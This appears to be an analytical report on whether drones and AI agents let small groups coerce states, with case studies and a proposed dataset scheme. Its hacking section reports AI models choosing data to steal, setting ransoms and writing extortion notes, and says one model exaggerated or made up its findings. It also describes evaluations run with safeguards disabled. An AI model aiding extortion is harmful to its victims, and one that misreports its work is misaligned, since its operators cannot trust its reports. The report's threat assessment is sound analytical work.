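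Overthrowing Assad was not coercion, but the rebels may have started with a smaller aim. They named the operation "Deterrence of Aggression" and presented it as a response to the shelling of Idlib, and New Lines reports that Aleppo "was never meant to fall". If Assad's army had held, the offensive might have tested whether HTS could force him to stop the shelling, but the army collapsed too quickly for any bargaining.

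### The Sahel and the blockade of Bamako

JNIM began using armed drones in 2023, mostly small commercial quadcopters that drop homemade bombs on army and militia positions, often just before a ground attack. It added FPV drones in 2025. Counts published in early 2026 put its drone strikes in Mali and Burkina Faso at roughly 70 since 2023. Islamic State affiliates in West Africa had carried out about 20, most of them in Nigeria, where militants dropped grenades on an army base in December 2024 and wounded several soldiers. These numbers are growing, but Myanmar's resistance carried out more drone attacks in January 2024 alone than all these groups did in more than two years.

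Money probably does not limit JNIM's use of drones. In October 2025 it freed Emirati hostages, reportedly for about $50 million, which would buy more than 100,000 AI-guided FPV drones at Ukrainian prices. The group would still need suppliers, trained pilots and explosives. It may also see little need for so many drones, since its fighters on motorcycles can already overrun isolated army posts.

JNIM put the most pressure on a government by stopping fuel lorries in Mali. The country is landlocked, and nearly all its fuel arrives by road from Senegal and Ivory Coast. In September 2025 the group declared a blockade on fuel imports. It presented this as retaliation for a government ban on selling fuel in jerrycans in rural areas, which the army had introduced to keep fuel from the insurgents. Fighters ambushed convoys on the main roads and burned dozens of tankers in a single attack that month.

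By late October, drivers in Bamako, the capital, were queuing for hours or days for fuel. The government closed schools and universities for two weeks, and the American embassy told its citizens to leave at once. A few thousand insurgents with rifles and motorcycles had disrupted life in a city of several million. Each burned tanker also discouraged other tanker drivers from making the trip, much as a few Houthi hits kept most container ships out of the Red Sea.

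The blockade met more of the requirements for coercion than JNIM's drone strikes did. JNIM made a specific demand that the government could grant, an end to the fuel ban. The harm reached the capital, and JNIM could relieve it by letting lorries through. It was less clear that JNIM would stop if the ban was lifted, since it also wanted to replace the government. From November, convoys escorted by the army and its Russian partners brought in more fuel, and schools reopened. At the end of 2025 the military government was still in power and had announced no concession. But officials and jihadists in Mali often make deals in private, so they may have agreed terms without announcing them.

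Better drones could make such a blockade harder to break. Escorts can fight off an ambush, but they would struggle to protect a long line of fuel tankers from FPV drones launched several kilometres away. JNIM's leverage would still come mainly from Mali's dependence on fuel delivered by road. The same drones would achieve much less against a country with its own ports and refineries.

### Do drones change how civil wars end?

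No cross-national estimate yet seems to exist of how much drones improve rebels' chances of winning a war or a concession. The closest work is a study by Doctor and Walsh, who sort militant drone attacks into four kinds adapted from Pape's work on air power. Denial and punishment are strategic, while interdiction (hitting supplies and reinforcements behind the front) and close air support help troops on the ground. They concluded that groups mostly use drones to help their troops. They made no statistical estimate and relied mainly on the Islamic State, Hezbollah and the Houthis, which they chose because these were prominent among the few groups that had killed opponents with drones.

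Their conclusion fits Myanmar and Syria fairly well, since infantry took the territory in both, but it may understate how much close air support can achieve. Myanmar's ethnic armies had fought for decades without taking so much territory, and the massed use of cheap bomber drones was one of the few new factors in 2023.

Estimating the effect would first require better data. Haugstvedt's worldwide dataset has 1,122 armed drone incidents from 2006 to 2023, over 91 percent of them in the Middle East and North Africa. That leaves about 100 for everywhere else, fewer than ACLED recorded for Myanmar's resistance in January 2024 alone. The dataset therefore probably misses most armed drone incidents in Myanmar, which has one of the world's largest drone wars.

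A simple comparison of rebels with and without drones would mislead, because strong groups are more likely to have them. HTS could build a drone unit partly because it already governed a region and ran an army, which would have helped it win even without drones. The result would also depend on when the study ended. Drones would look decisive in a study of Myanmar that stopped in mid-2024, but much less so in one that ran to the end of 2025.

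## Hacking and extortion of governments with AI agents

Guidance software takes over from an FPV drone's pilot for less than a minute of a flight, and few criminals or insurgents with drones use it. In hacking, much of the skilled labour is now done by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Hackers also don't need infantry, launch sites or a coastline, so more of their organisation consists of people AI might replace. If AI is lowering the minimum scale needed to coerce a state, the effect should be easiest to see in hacking.

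### Costa Rica before AI agents, 2022

Costa Rica, a country of about 5 million people, suffered one of the worst cyberattacks on any government before AI agents existed. It was a ransomware attack, in which hackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, often while threatening to publish stolen data. On the night of 17 April 2022, the Russia-based gang Conti began attacking the finance ministry. Over the following weeks, Conti and a second gang attacked nearly 30 public institutions. Conti's core team had 62 people, according to leaked messages, though its numbers sometimes reached 100. Ordinary programmers earned $1,500 to $2,000 a month.

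The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems. According to Q Costa Rica, importers had to use paper forms that took days to process. Payroll errors affected about 16,000 education workers, 3,000 of whom received nothing. One estimate put business losses at $30 million a day, while CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* gives about $125 million for the first 48 hours.

Conti demanded $10 million, offered a 35 percent discount for quick payment, and later raised its price to $20 million. It urged Costa Ricans to press their government to pay and said it was "determined to overthrow the government", according to Reed (2022). President Carlos Alvarado and his successor, Rodrigo Chaves, both refused to pay. Chaves declared a national emergency on taking office on 8 May. Officials restored the tax system in mid-June and the customs system on 24 June.

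Even at $30 million a day, one day of disruption cost three times the first ransom. Conti argued that paying would have been cheaper. But paying in public would have encouraged other gangs, and Costa Rica had no assurance that the attacks would stop. On 31 May the second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and asked for $5 million. Nearly 17,000 patients missed appointments in two days. At least one security researcher thought the two gangs were working together, so paying Conti might not have helped much.

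### How much of the work AI does

Three years later, a single criminal used AI to carry out most of an extortion campaign. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the criminal used Claude, the company's AI model, against at least 17 organisations, including government institutions and emergency services. Claude chose which data to steal, studied victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say whether anyone had paid.

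In September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check them. The group was spying, which works best if the victim never notices, so the campaign was not an attempt at coercion.

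Suppose that 40 of Conti's core team of 62 were hackers and programmers (an invented split). If AI did 80 to 90 percent of their work, the gang would need only 4 to 8 of them, and the core team would shrink to between 26 and 30 people. That is a cut of more than half, compared with only 15 percent from quadrupling the hit rate in the earlier drone example. The real cut would probably be smaller, because agents also do work that a human team would have skipped, so AI could do 90 percent of the work without replacing 90 percent of the hackers.

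Small groups and individuals were soon working in similar ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals. One French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to AI models, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks and took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. Affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and used it to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work, but people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

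These accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The company sees only what happens on its own service and chose the most notable cases, so the accounts don't show how common such attacks are or how often they fail.

AI has also begun to negotiate ransoms, which Conti paid people to do. According to CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026), the security firm Sysdig described in July 2026 what it called the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent, although people had prepared the attack. In November, Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reported that Russian hackers had used AI to set a ransom for an Israeli company's files and negotiate the payment. Some hackers now launch so many attacks that they are too busy to collect ransoms, according to TechRadar's *We are too busy currently*. They are short of negotiators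 rather than hackers, and AI could reduce that shortage too.

### What the newest models can do in tests

The cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report did not use its strongest models, which had stricter safeguards. Tests give a better idea of what such models could do. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of the institute's simulated company networks. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

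By December, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's most difficult network, which was hardened against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), both succeeded without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price, attacking 30 such networks (about the number of institutions hit in Costa Rica) would cost about $5,000, roughly what Conti paid a programmer for three months.

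A real attack would be harder, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, "Elite".

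AISI nevertheless thinks its result supports rating both models "Critical", OpenAI's level for models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help.

A small group can't buy these models without safeguards, so it would have to get around the safeguards, steal access, or wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. If that gap holds, a group could be running a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. But AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

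### Why breaking in is not yet coercion

In late November 2026, Britain and Canada disclosed attacks that they linked to AI. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down on 26 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled but did not explain what AI had done (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November, shut the system down and restored it three days later (Percival, 2026, *Canada's AI cyberattack warning*).

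Neither government has named an attacker or disclosed a demand. Burnham promised to push for international AI safeguards when Britain chairs the G20 next year (Gillies, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*, 2026). He also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences (ThreatRoundup, *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled*, 2026). The attack influenced policy, but probably not in a way the attackers wanted.

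The attackers would have had to cause lasting harm to coerce either government. Britain kept paying pensions and benefits while its websites were down. A victim with good backups can often restore its computer systems within days, whereas a damaged refinery may need months of repairs. Hackers who want to keep up the pressure have to find a new way in each time the victim repairs its systems. Agents could make this easier because they can look for openings around the clock.

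The attackers would also have needed a believable demand. In June 2025 a group called Brigada Cyber PC threatened to publish data on everyone in Paraguay unless the government paid $7.4 million, about a dollar per citizen. The government said the data came from earlier breaches and denied paying. The data appeared online two days later. Even when hackers have valuable data, they can't prove they have deleted every copy. As with cheap drones, a deal with one group doesn't bind the others.

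Finally, a group has to survive the response. Conti shut down within weeks of attacking Costa Rica. By then someone had leaked about 60,000 of its internal messages because it supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the United States had offered up to $10 million for information on its leaders. Many of its members joined other gangs, including Hive. The FBI infiltrated Hive in July 2022, secretly obtained keys to unlock victims' files, and helped take down its servers in January 2023.

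AI could make a hacking operation harder to destroy, because a lone hacker with agents has no colleagues to leak messages or inform for the police. But if the hacker uses a commercial model, the company that runs it can detect the misuse and cut off access. A hacker running an open-weight model would not depend on such a company.

### The same tools in defence

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws, so early access may have helped them less than the model's hacking scores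 suggest.

AI can also help prove that certain flaws are absent. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, had previously taken 20 person-years. But each proof covers only particular properties under stated conditions, and it can't stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

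A more basic problem is that most governments are slow to fix weaknesses they already know about. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not exploit new weaknesses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) warns that AI helps attackers find and use known weaknesses faster, which leaves less time to respond.

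Defensive tools also protect a state only if it uses them. Spain gave Costa Rica protective software after the Conti attacks, but when Hive struck the social security fund weeks later, fewer than 15 of the fund's computers had it. The attack affected more than 9,000 computers. AI may therefore lower the threshold for coercion mainly in states that are slow to fix their systems, and could make states that use the new tools well harder to coerce.

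### Ransoms and policy concessions

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have changed a policy to satisfy an AI-assisted group. But governments do sometimes pay hackers. A small American county paid the extortion group Kairos about $1 million in June 2025 to keep 1.6 million stolen files private, according to SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026). Kairos first demanded $3 million and negotiated for 28 days. Nothing in the account suggests that Kairos used AI, so getting money from a small local government evidently didn't require agents.

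Policy concessions are harder to extract than payments. A county can make one payment quietly, but a national government usually has to change a policy in public, and it can reverse the change once the threat has passed. Mexico, for example, released Ovidio Guzmán under pressure and recaptured him three years later. To make a policy change last, hackers would have to remain able to hurt the government the whole time.

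The absence of policy concessions is weak evidence that AI-assisted groups can't win them, because few seem to have tried. Criminals mostly want money, and spies want to stay hidden. Even Conti, which talked of overthrowing a government, was asking for $20 million. A better test would be a group that did as much damage as Conti but made a modest political demand of a state with poor backups. Causing that much damage in 2022 took a gang of 60 to 100 people, few of whom had any reason to give up a ransom for a political cause. With AI agents, a handful of committed activists might be able to attempt such an attack.

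## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AI performs a far larger share of the tasks in hacking than in any of the drone campaigns, but no government has publicly changed a policy to satisfy an AI-assisted group. Most concessions to armed groups went to large organisations whose weapons used little or no AI. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would have happened with the same people and hardware but no AI.

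| Case | Size of the actor | Sponsor | Main weapon | Highest step of autonomy in regular use | Demand | Concession | Likely result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russian oil, 2025–26 | State of over 30 million people | Western governments | Long-range one-way drones | Pre-set navigation | Energy ceasefire; end of the war | None by early December 2026 | Much the same, since refineries don't move |
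| Houthis against the United States, 2025 | About 350,000 fighters | Iran | Missiles, drones, explosive boats | Pre-set navigation | Stop bombing Yemen | Granted, in return for the safety of American ships | The same |
| Houthis against Saudi Arabia, 2024 | As above | Iran | Threat of missiles and drones | Pre-set navigation | Drop measures against banks in Sanaa | Granted | The same |
| Houthis against Saudi Arabia, 2026 | As above | Iran | Missiles, drones, ground troops | Pre-set navigation | End the blockade and airstrikes | Refused so far | The same |
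| Mexican cartels' drone attacks | Thousands in the largest cartel | None | Small drones that drop bombs | Remote control | None known on the national government | None known | The same |
| Colombian armed groups | Thousands | None | Small drones that drop bombs | Remote control | Mostly unstated; control of trafficking and mining areas | None known | The same |
| Culiacán, Mexico, 2019 | Hundreds of gunmen from a larger cartel | None | Rifles, roadblocks, hostages | None | Release one prisoner | Granted, then reversed in 2023 | No AI involved |
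| Myanmar's resistance | Tens of thousands | No open sponsor | Infantry with bomb-dropping drones | Remote control | End of military rule; ethnic self-rule | None, but large gains by force | The same |
| HTS in Syria, 2024 | 10,000–30,000 | Turkish-backed allies | Infantry with one-way and FPV drones | Pre-set routes | Assad's removal | None; it overthrew him | The same |
| JNIM in Mali, 2025 | About 6,000 | None known | Rifles and motorcycles | Remote control | End limits on rural fuel sales | None announced by the end of 2025 | The same |
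| Conti against Costa Rica, 2022 | 60–100 | None known | Ransomware | No AI agents | $10 million, later $20 million | Refused | No AI agents involved |
| AI-assisted extortion, 2025–26 | One person to a small team | None known | Stolen data | Agents do most of the work; people choose targets | Money | No known change of policy | Fewer victims per criminal |

### Five explanations for the concessions

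National governments clearly gave way in three of these cases: the United States in 2025, Saudi Arabia in 2024 and Mexico in 2019. Three concessions are too few for statistical analysis, and all the cases were included because they were prominent. Each explanation can still be tested against the case that fits it worst.

Of these cases, cheap hardware helped Myanmar's resistance in 2023 the most. Mexico least fits the idea that such hardware helps small groups coerce a state. The cartels aren't known to have won anything from the national government by using drones, while gunmen in Culiacán freed Ovidio Guzmán without them. This comparison slightly understates what drones can do, because the cartels that used them mostly weren't demanding anything from the government.

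The best evidence that AI is shrinking the minimum scale is the lone criminal who used Claude for an extortion campaign that would otherwise have taken a team. The best evidence against this is the Houthis, who won more from governments than any other armed group in the table with very little AI in their weapons. AI may therefore be shrinking the minimum scale for hacking but not yet for drones.

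The Houthis are also the strongest evidence that sponsors matter, since they could not easily have replaced what Iran gave them. Ukraine has much richer backers, but they have sometimes pressed it to hold back, and Russia has refused both its demands. A sponsor probably matters most when a group has to keep attacking for months under fire. The gunmen in Culiacán needed no sponsor because they had to keep up the pressure for only an afternoon.

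A target's exposure explains the behaviour of companies well, but that of governments less well. Most container lines left the Red Sea even though the Houthis attacked only a small share of ships. Israel lost the use of its Red Sea port but made no concession that was clearly due to the Houthis, while the United States, which had little trade at risk, agreed to a truce. Mali's rulers held out even when their capital was short of fuel.

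Weak resolve has better support, some of it from an earlier Houthi campaign. Doctor and Walsh count 115 Houthi drone attacks between April 2018 and October 2019, of which 62 hit civilian airports or critical infrastructure. Saudi Arabia stayed in the war despite sustained attacks on its regional airports. In September 2019 the Houthis said they had dozens of targets within range in the United Arab Emirates, which was fighting on the Saudi side. The Emirates finished withdrawing its forces the following February.

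Doctor and Walsh think Houthi threats probably influenced the Emirates' decision to reduce its forces, along with the fading chance of victory. The reduction began before the September threat, so that threat can't be the whole explanation. Saudi Arabia had much more reason to stay because it borders Yemen and the Emirates doesn't.

Costa Rica is the strongest evidence against weak resolve as an explanation. Conti's ransom demand was small compared with the damage, but the government refused to pay. "Weak resolve" can also easily become a label for any government that gives in, which would make the explanation impossible to disprove. A fairer test is to judge in advance how much the government would lose by meeting the demand.

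All three concessions were cheap by that test. Russia, Myanmar's generals and Saudi Arabia in 2026 all faced much larger demands and refused them.

Modest demands did not win concessions in Costa Rica or, as far as anyone has announced, in Mali. Both governments had reason to doubt that the attacks would end, since a second gang was also attacking Costa Rica and JNIM ultimately wanted to replace Mali's government. By contrast, the Houthis had already shown that they could stop, and the gunmen in Culiacán had little reason to stay once they had Guzmán. A modest demand and a believable promise to stop therefore seem to explain the concessions better than any weapon does, though with only three successes the pattern could be chance. Each successful coercer also had at least several hundred armed people to call on.

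### Does autonomy favour the weak or the strong?

Scholars have mostly asked whether autonomous weapons help weaker forces more than stronger ones, which is a slightly different question from whether threshold scale has fallen. A weapon could help both sides equally and still let a smaller group do enough harm to force a concession, or it could help the weaker side in battle without lowering the threshold, if the group still needed as large a fixed organisation.

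Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, made an early argument in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016) that weaker actors would gain power. He expected 3D printing to make drones plentiful and autonomy to remove the need for pilots and for radio links that an enemy could jam. The small size of the warheads would matter less if the drones hit fuel, ammunition or parked aircraft, because the target would supply most of the explosion.

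Several of his predictions have held up. He expected damage to a few ships to raise insurance rates sharply, and he warned that aircraft would be vulnerable on the ground, as Russia's were in June 2025. He also imagined the Islamic State showing Kuwait that it could hit an airliner at its main airport, then offering not to hit one if Kuwait denied landing rights to countries supporting the Iraqi government. The Houthis' threat to Saudi banks, airports and ports in 2024 worked in much the same way.

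Hammes was less accurate about production and AI. He calculated that a small factory with a hundred printers could make 10,000 drones a day, though he recognised that assembly and shipping would be the limit. Ukraine's hundreds of drone firms together made only about 12,000 FPV drones a day in 2025. He also thought AI made the combination of technologies so dangerous, but the Houthis drove up insurance rates using very little AI.

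Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, explains why AI might spread to armed groups when nuclear weapons did not. Nuclear weapons take great wealth and specialised science, and the states that have them try hard to stop others getting them. Companies and universities develop much of AI for civilian use, and some of it is open source. Her main evidence on drones was a count of 440 attacks by non-state groups, but she noted that nobody had yet used a fully autonomous drone to engage a target. The attacks therefore showed how far cheap drones had spread, but little about autonomy. The cases give more support to her expectation that AI would help hackers find weaknesses and extort money.

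Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that pilots are scarce and take time to train, whereas software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. As skill moves from the pilot into the software, poorer forces can get it more cheaply, and one person might eventually launch a hundred drones. Someone would still have to build, transport and repair the drones. He expects AI to change cyberwarfare much faster than physical combat, which fits the contrast between the hacking and drone cases.

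Scharre also predicted in CNAS's *Counter-Swarm* (2015) that armed groups might adopt swarms more eagerly than the American military, which had invested heavily in expensive platforms and established ways of fighting. Nobody in the table regularly uses swarms. Myanmar's resistance did adopt cheap drones well before the army, but the army later caught up.

### Returns, surveillance, parts and countermeasures

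Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* argues that Hammes, Scharre and Kreps skipped several questions, including whether extra drones bring diminishing returns. A rich army that can buy twenty drones gains little if they are only slightly more effective than one, but it gains a large advantage if they are twenty times as effective.

Whether later attacks achieve more or less than early ones depends on the target. In the Red Sea they achieved less, because the first few had already driven away most container ships. In Russia they achieved more, because shortages came only after earlier strikes had used up the refineries' spare capacity. A small group therefore does better against nervous shipowners than against a large industry with reserves.

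Air defences can also make returns increase. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, applies to drones a model that the naval analyst Wayne Hughes developed for exchanges of missiles. Its basic form is:

**Ships lost = (attackers × accurate missiles each fires − defenders × missiles each stops) ÷ hits needed to sink a ship**

Suppose ten boats each fire four accurate missiles at five ships, and each ship can stop six. Ten of the 40 missiles get through, which is enough to sink all five ships if each sinks after two hits. With only 30 missiles, the boats would have sunk nothing. Hughes concluded that a weaker force could beat a stronger fleet if it spread out and fired first. But if each ship could stop eight missiles, all 40 would fail. A modest improvement in the defence can therefore make a small attacker's arsenal useless.

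The Georgetown article also predicts that surveillance will help governments more than insurgents. A drone that misidentifies a truck does much less harm if it is only watching than if it attacks, so armies can use unreliable software for surveillance sooner than for strikes. Insurgents also have more to hide, such as smuggling routes and workshops, and a small group may not survive the loss of one workshop or a few key people. The cases offer little direct evidence for this, though. Ukraine's Delta system automatically recognises enemy equipment on a front between two armies, which is a different problem from finding twenty people in a city.

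Colombian traffickers have obtained drone parts easily, but Myanmar's resistance has found it much harder since China restricted exports. A group that depends on one neighbour for its drones can lose its supply if that neighbour's policy changes.

The article's historical parallel for countermeasures is the torpedo boat. In the late nineteenth century, some French strategists thought these small, cheap boats would make Britain's large warships indefensible. Navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and the destroyer, a new type of ship that was itself fast and fairly small. Ukraine's interceptor drones are a similar response to the Shahed. The author accepts that cheap weapons such as the AK-47 and the roadside bomb helped poorer fighters, and objects only to assuming that autonomous drones will do the same.

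### Why skilled militaries might keep their lead

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests the idea on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, in which a force the enemy detects is likely to be hit. Winning that contest takes jammers, radars, well-trained crews and careful planning, and strong militaries have more of all these. An earlier version, Calcara and Gilli (2021), concluded that drones had not narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker actors.

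That finding covers only large drones, with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms, that fly at medium altitude for many hours. Losing one costs an army much more than losing an FPV drone. The study therefore can't rule out that small drones help the weak, and Myanmar in late 2023 suggests they can.

Later events in Myanmar fit the theory better. Calcara and colleagues argued that an outside power could restore the balance in a drone-heavy war by giving its ally air defences, jammers and skilled personnel. The Myanmar army recovered with some help from China and Russia, roughly as they would have expected. The Egmont Institute's *No Monopoly Left* notes that cheap drones have spread to states that previously had none, as well as to armed groups.

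Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, is more interested in threats than in battles. Strategists have long held that a threat is more believable when it requires a sacrifice, because a bluffing government would not make one. Zegart (2014) questioned this, suggesting that drone threats, which require less sacrifice, might work better than sending troops. In later research, summarised in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she argues that in a long war the target mainly wants to know whether the coercer will keep going. A threat to continue is easier to believe if attacking is cheap and puts no pilots at risk.

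Zegart's evidence is a survey of 259 foreign military officers. She studied advanced drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, held by states whose opponents have none, and she excluded quadcopters. Extending her argument to small groups is therefore a guess, but the Houthis fit part of it, since they kept attacking ships for over a year despite American and British bombing.

Ukraine's campaign suggests that a believable threat may not be enough to coerce a state. By late 2026 Moscow had little reason to doubt that the refinery strikes would continue, but it still refused to stop attacking Ukraine's power grid. Cheap attacks can also make a promise to stop less believable, because a group that can resume them at little cost gives up little by pausing. Grieco and Hutto found something similar for American drone strikes, and evidence from actual strikes deserves more weight than a survey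 of officers.

### Will better onboard AI return the advantage to rich states?

*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, a student essay from Carnegie AI Safety, accepts that cheap guidance modules have helped weaker forces but expects the trend to reverse. It discusses hypothetical drones carrying language models that can plan a mission, choose a target and coordinate with other drones. Small models might be cheap, but they would need current battlefield information, which the United States and China have the satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply. The essay notes that the American military's Maven software was drawing on 179 live data feeds in 2024.

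This seems more likely to hold for attacks on armies than for attacks on fixed sites. Finding a hidden missile launcher takes a lot of current intelligence, but anyone can look up the position of a refinery, and most merchant ships broadcast theirs. A group trying to coerce a state by punishment could choose targets that take very little data to locate.

Hardware also limits what drones can do for now. Davis estimates that a drone could carry an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip, but that its battery would run the chip for only about ten seconds. Smaller chips can run simpler models, and a drone can send its data to a computer on the ground, though that requires a link the enemy may be able to jam. Hackers avoid both problems because their agents run in data centres and can gather much of what they need from the victim's own network. Better models could therefore strengthen small hacking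 groups even if better drones favour large armies.

### Hurting a state, denying it an area, coercing it and defeating it

Some of the disagreement comes from treating four outcomes as one. A group hurts a state when it does damage the state cares about. It denies the state an area when it makes a road, sea or town too dangerous to use. It coerces the state when it makes the government change a decision, and defeats the state when it takes away the government's power to decide. Denying an area can help with coercion by denial, but a government can lose the use of a road for months without giving in.

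The threshold for hurting a state has almost certainly fallen, mostly because of cheap hardware. In hacking, AI has probably lowered it too, since one person can now attack many organisations at once.

The minimum scale needed to deny an area has probably fallen too. Davis calculates that one drone operator could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank was close enough to use its gun. More than 130 FPV drones cost about as much as one Javelin anti-tank missile, so the operator can miss many times and still spend less than the price of one missile. At sea, Scharre points out, Ukraine largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet with explosive boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total. An armed group's drone attacks on soldiers at El Plateado are a smaller example.

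Keeping an area closed is harder than closing it. Container lines began returning to the Red Sea once the Houthis narrowed their threats, and Myanmar's army reopened roads after it got better jammers. In the near future, AI guidance could make the most difference to drone warfare by helping attackers keep an area closed. CNAS (2024) judged jamming and other electronic warfare the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine, and terminal guidance weakens that defence.

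There is no clear sign that the threshold for coercing a state has fallen. The cartel in Culiacán used no drones, and the Houthis are a very large group with a sponsor, far larger than the organisation behind the Beirut bombers of 1983. Governments may also withstand more harm than attackers expect. CNAS found it unclear whether Russia's long-range strikes had weakened Ukrainians' support for the war, and nearly three more years of bombing have not made Ukraine accept Russia's terms. The threshold is most likely to fall next in hacking, but hardly anyone has yet tried to use AI agents to win a political concession.

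The evidence on defeating a state is mixed and covers only large groups. Drones helped HTS overthrow Assad, but his army was already weak. Myanmar's resistance had drones but still needed tens of thousands of fighters to take and hold territory.

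## How forecasters could measure a falling threshold

National governments clearly gave way only three times in the cases compared above, which is too few to show whether the threshold for coercing a state has moved. Forecasters could learn more by recording every attempt, including the failures. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as coercion, because otherwise anyone who expects a trend can find one by choosing which cases to count.

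### What counts as a coercion event

The closest model is a dataset of threats between states. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) records 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them (41 percent), or about one a year worldwide. Concessions to small armed groups are probably rarer.

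Several of Sechser's rules would work for armed groups too. He required an explicit demand, since misunderstanding alone can make a threat fail. He included threats that look like bluffs in hindsight, since the target might not have known they were bluffs. He recorded what a challenger took by force separately from what the target gave up, so the HTS capture of Damascus would count as a victory but not as a concession. He did not count a threat as successful when the target changed its behavior for another reason. For example, Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but by then the American threat of force had faded.

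Sechser left out armed groups and threats made during a war. The wartime exclusion alone would rule out nearly everything the Houthis have done. A dataset on small groups would need to include both, and it could use the following rules.

| What to record | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Demand | The group asks a national government for a specific act before the government concedes, either in public or in a message that a mediator or the government later confirms |
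| Concession | The government carries out the act within 12 months of the group's latest threat. Coders mark it full, partial or none, and note anything the group gave in return |
| Grade | 1: money, a prisoner or a short pause. 2: a change of national policy, or withdrawal from a foreign conflict. 3: home territory or a share of power |
| Cause | Two independent accounts link the concession to the threat. Otherwise coders mark it "disputed" |
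| Duration | Months until the government reverses the concession |
| Size | Everyone in the organisation, from estimates published before the demand, with the full range |
| Sponsor | None, supplies only, weapons and training, or troops fighting alongside |
| Autonomy | The highest of the five steps in regular use, and how good the evidence is |

Under these rules, Mexico's release of Ovidio Guzmán is a full concession of grade 1 that lasted a little over three years. The American truce with the Houthis, who agreed in return not to attack American ships, is grade 2. The Emirates' withdrawal from Yemen counts as disputed, because it began before the Houthis made their threat in September 2019.

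The 12-month limit is a compromise. A longer one would credit groups with government actions they didn't cause, and a shorter one would miss concessions that governments delay to avoid looking weak. Whatever the limit, the dataset would tend to miss secret concessions, which are probably the kind small groups are most likely to win.

Autonomy would be the hardest item to code. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces a report that Ukrainian drones chose and killed targets without human oversight to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed the report, and Ukraine officially does not field such weapons. The RAND Forecasting Initiative dealt with a similar problem in a question about American drones by requiring a statement from someone authorized to speak on the matter. That rule makes a question easy to settle, but it counts secret use as no use. Coders could record both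 their best estimate of the level of autonomy and the highest level that someone has confirmed.

Software could help find attempts to coerce states in news reports. CAMEO, a scheme for classifying political events, has a code for threatening a blockade, which would fit the Houthis' ban on Saudi shipping. But one of Parus Analytics' examples of this code is a threat by French farmers to blockade Paris, so people would still have to sort the results.

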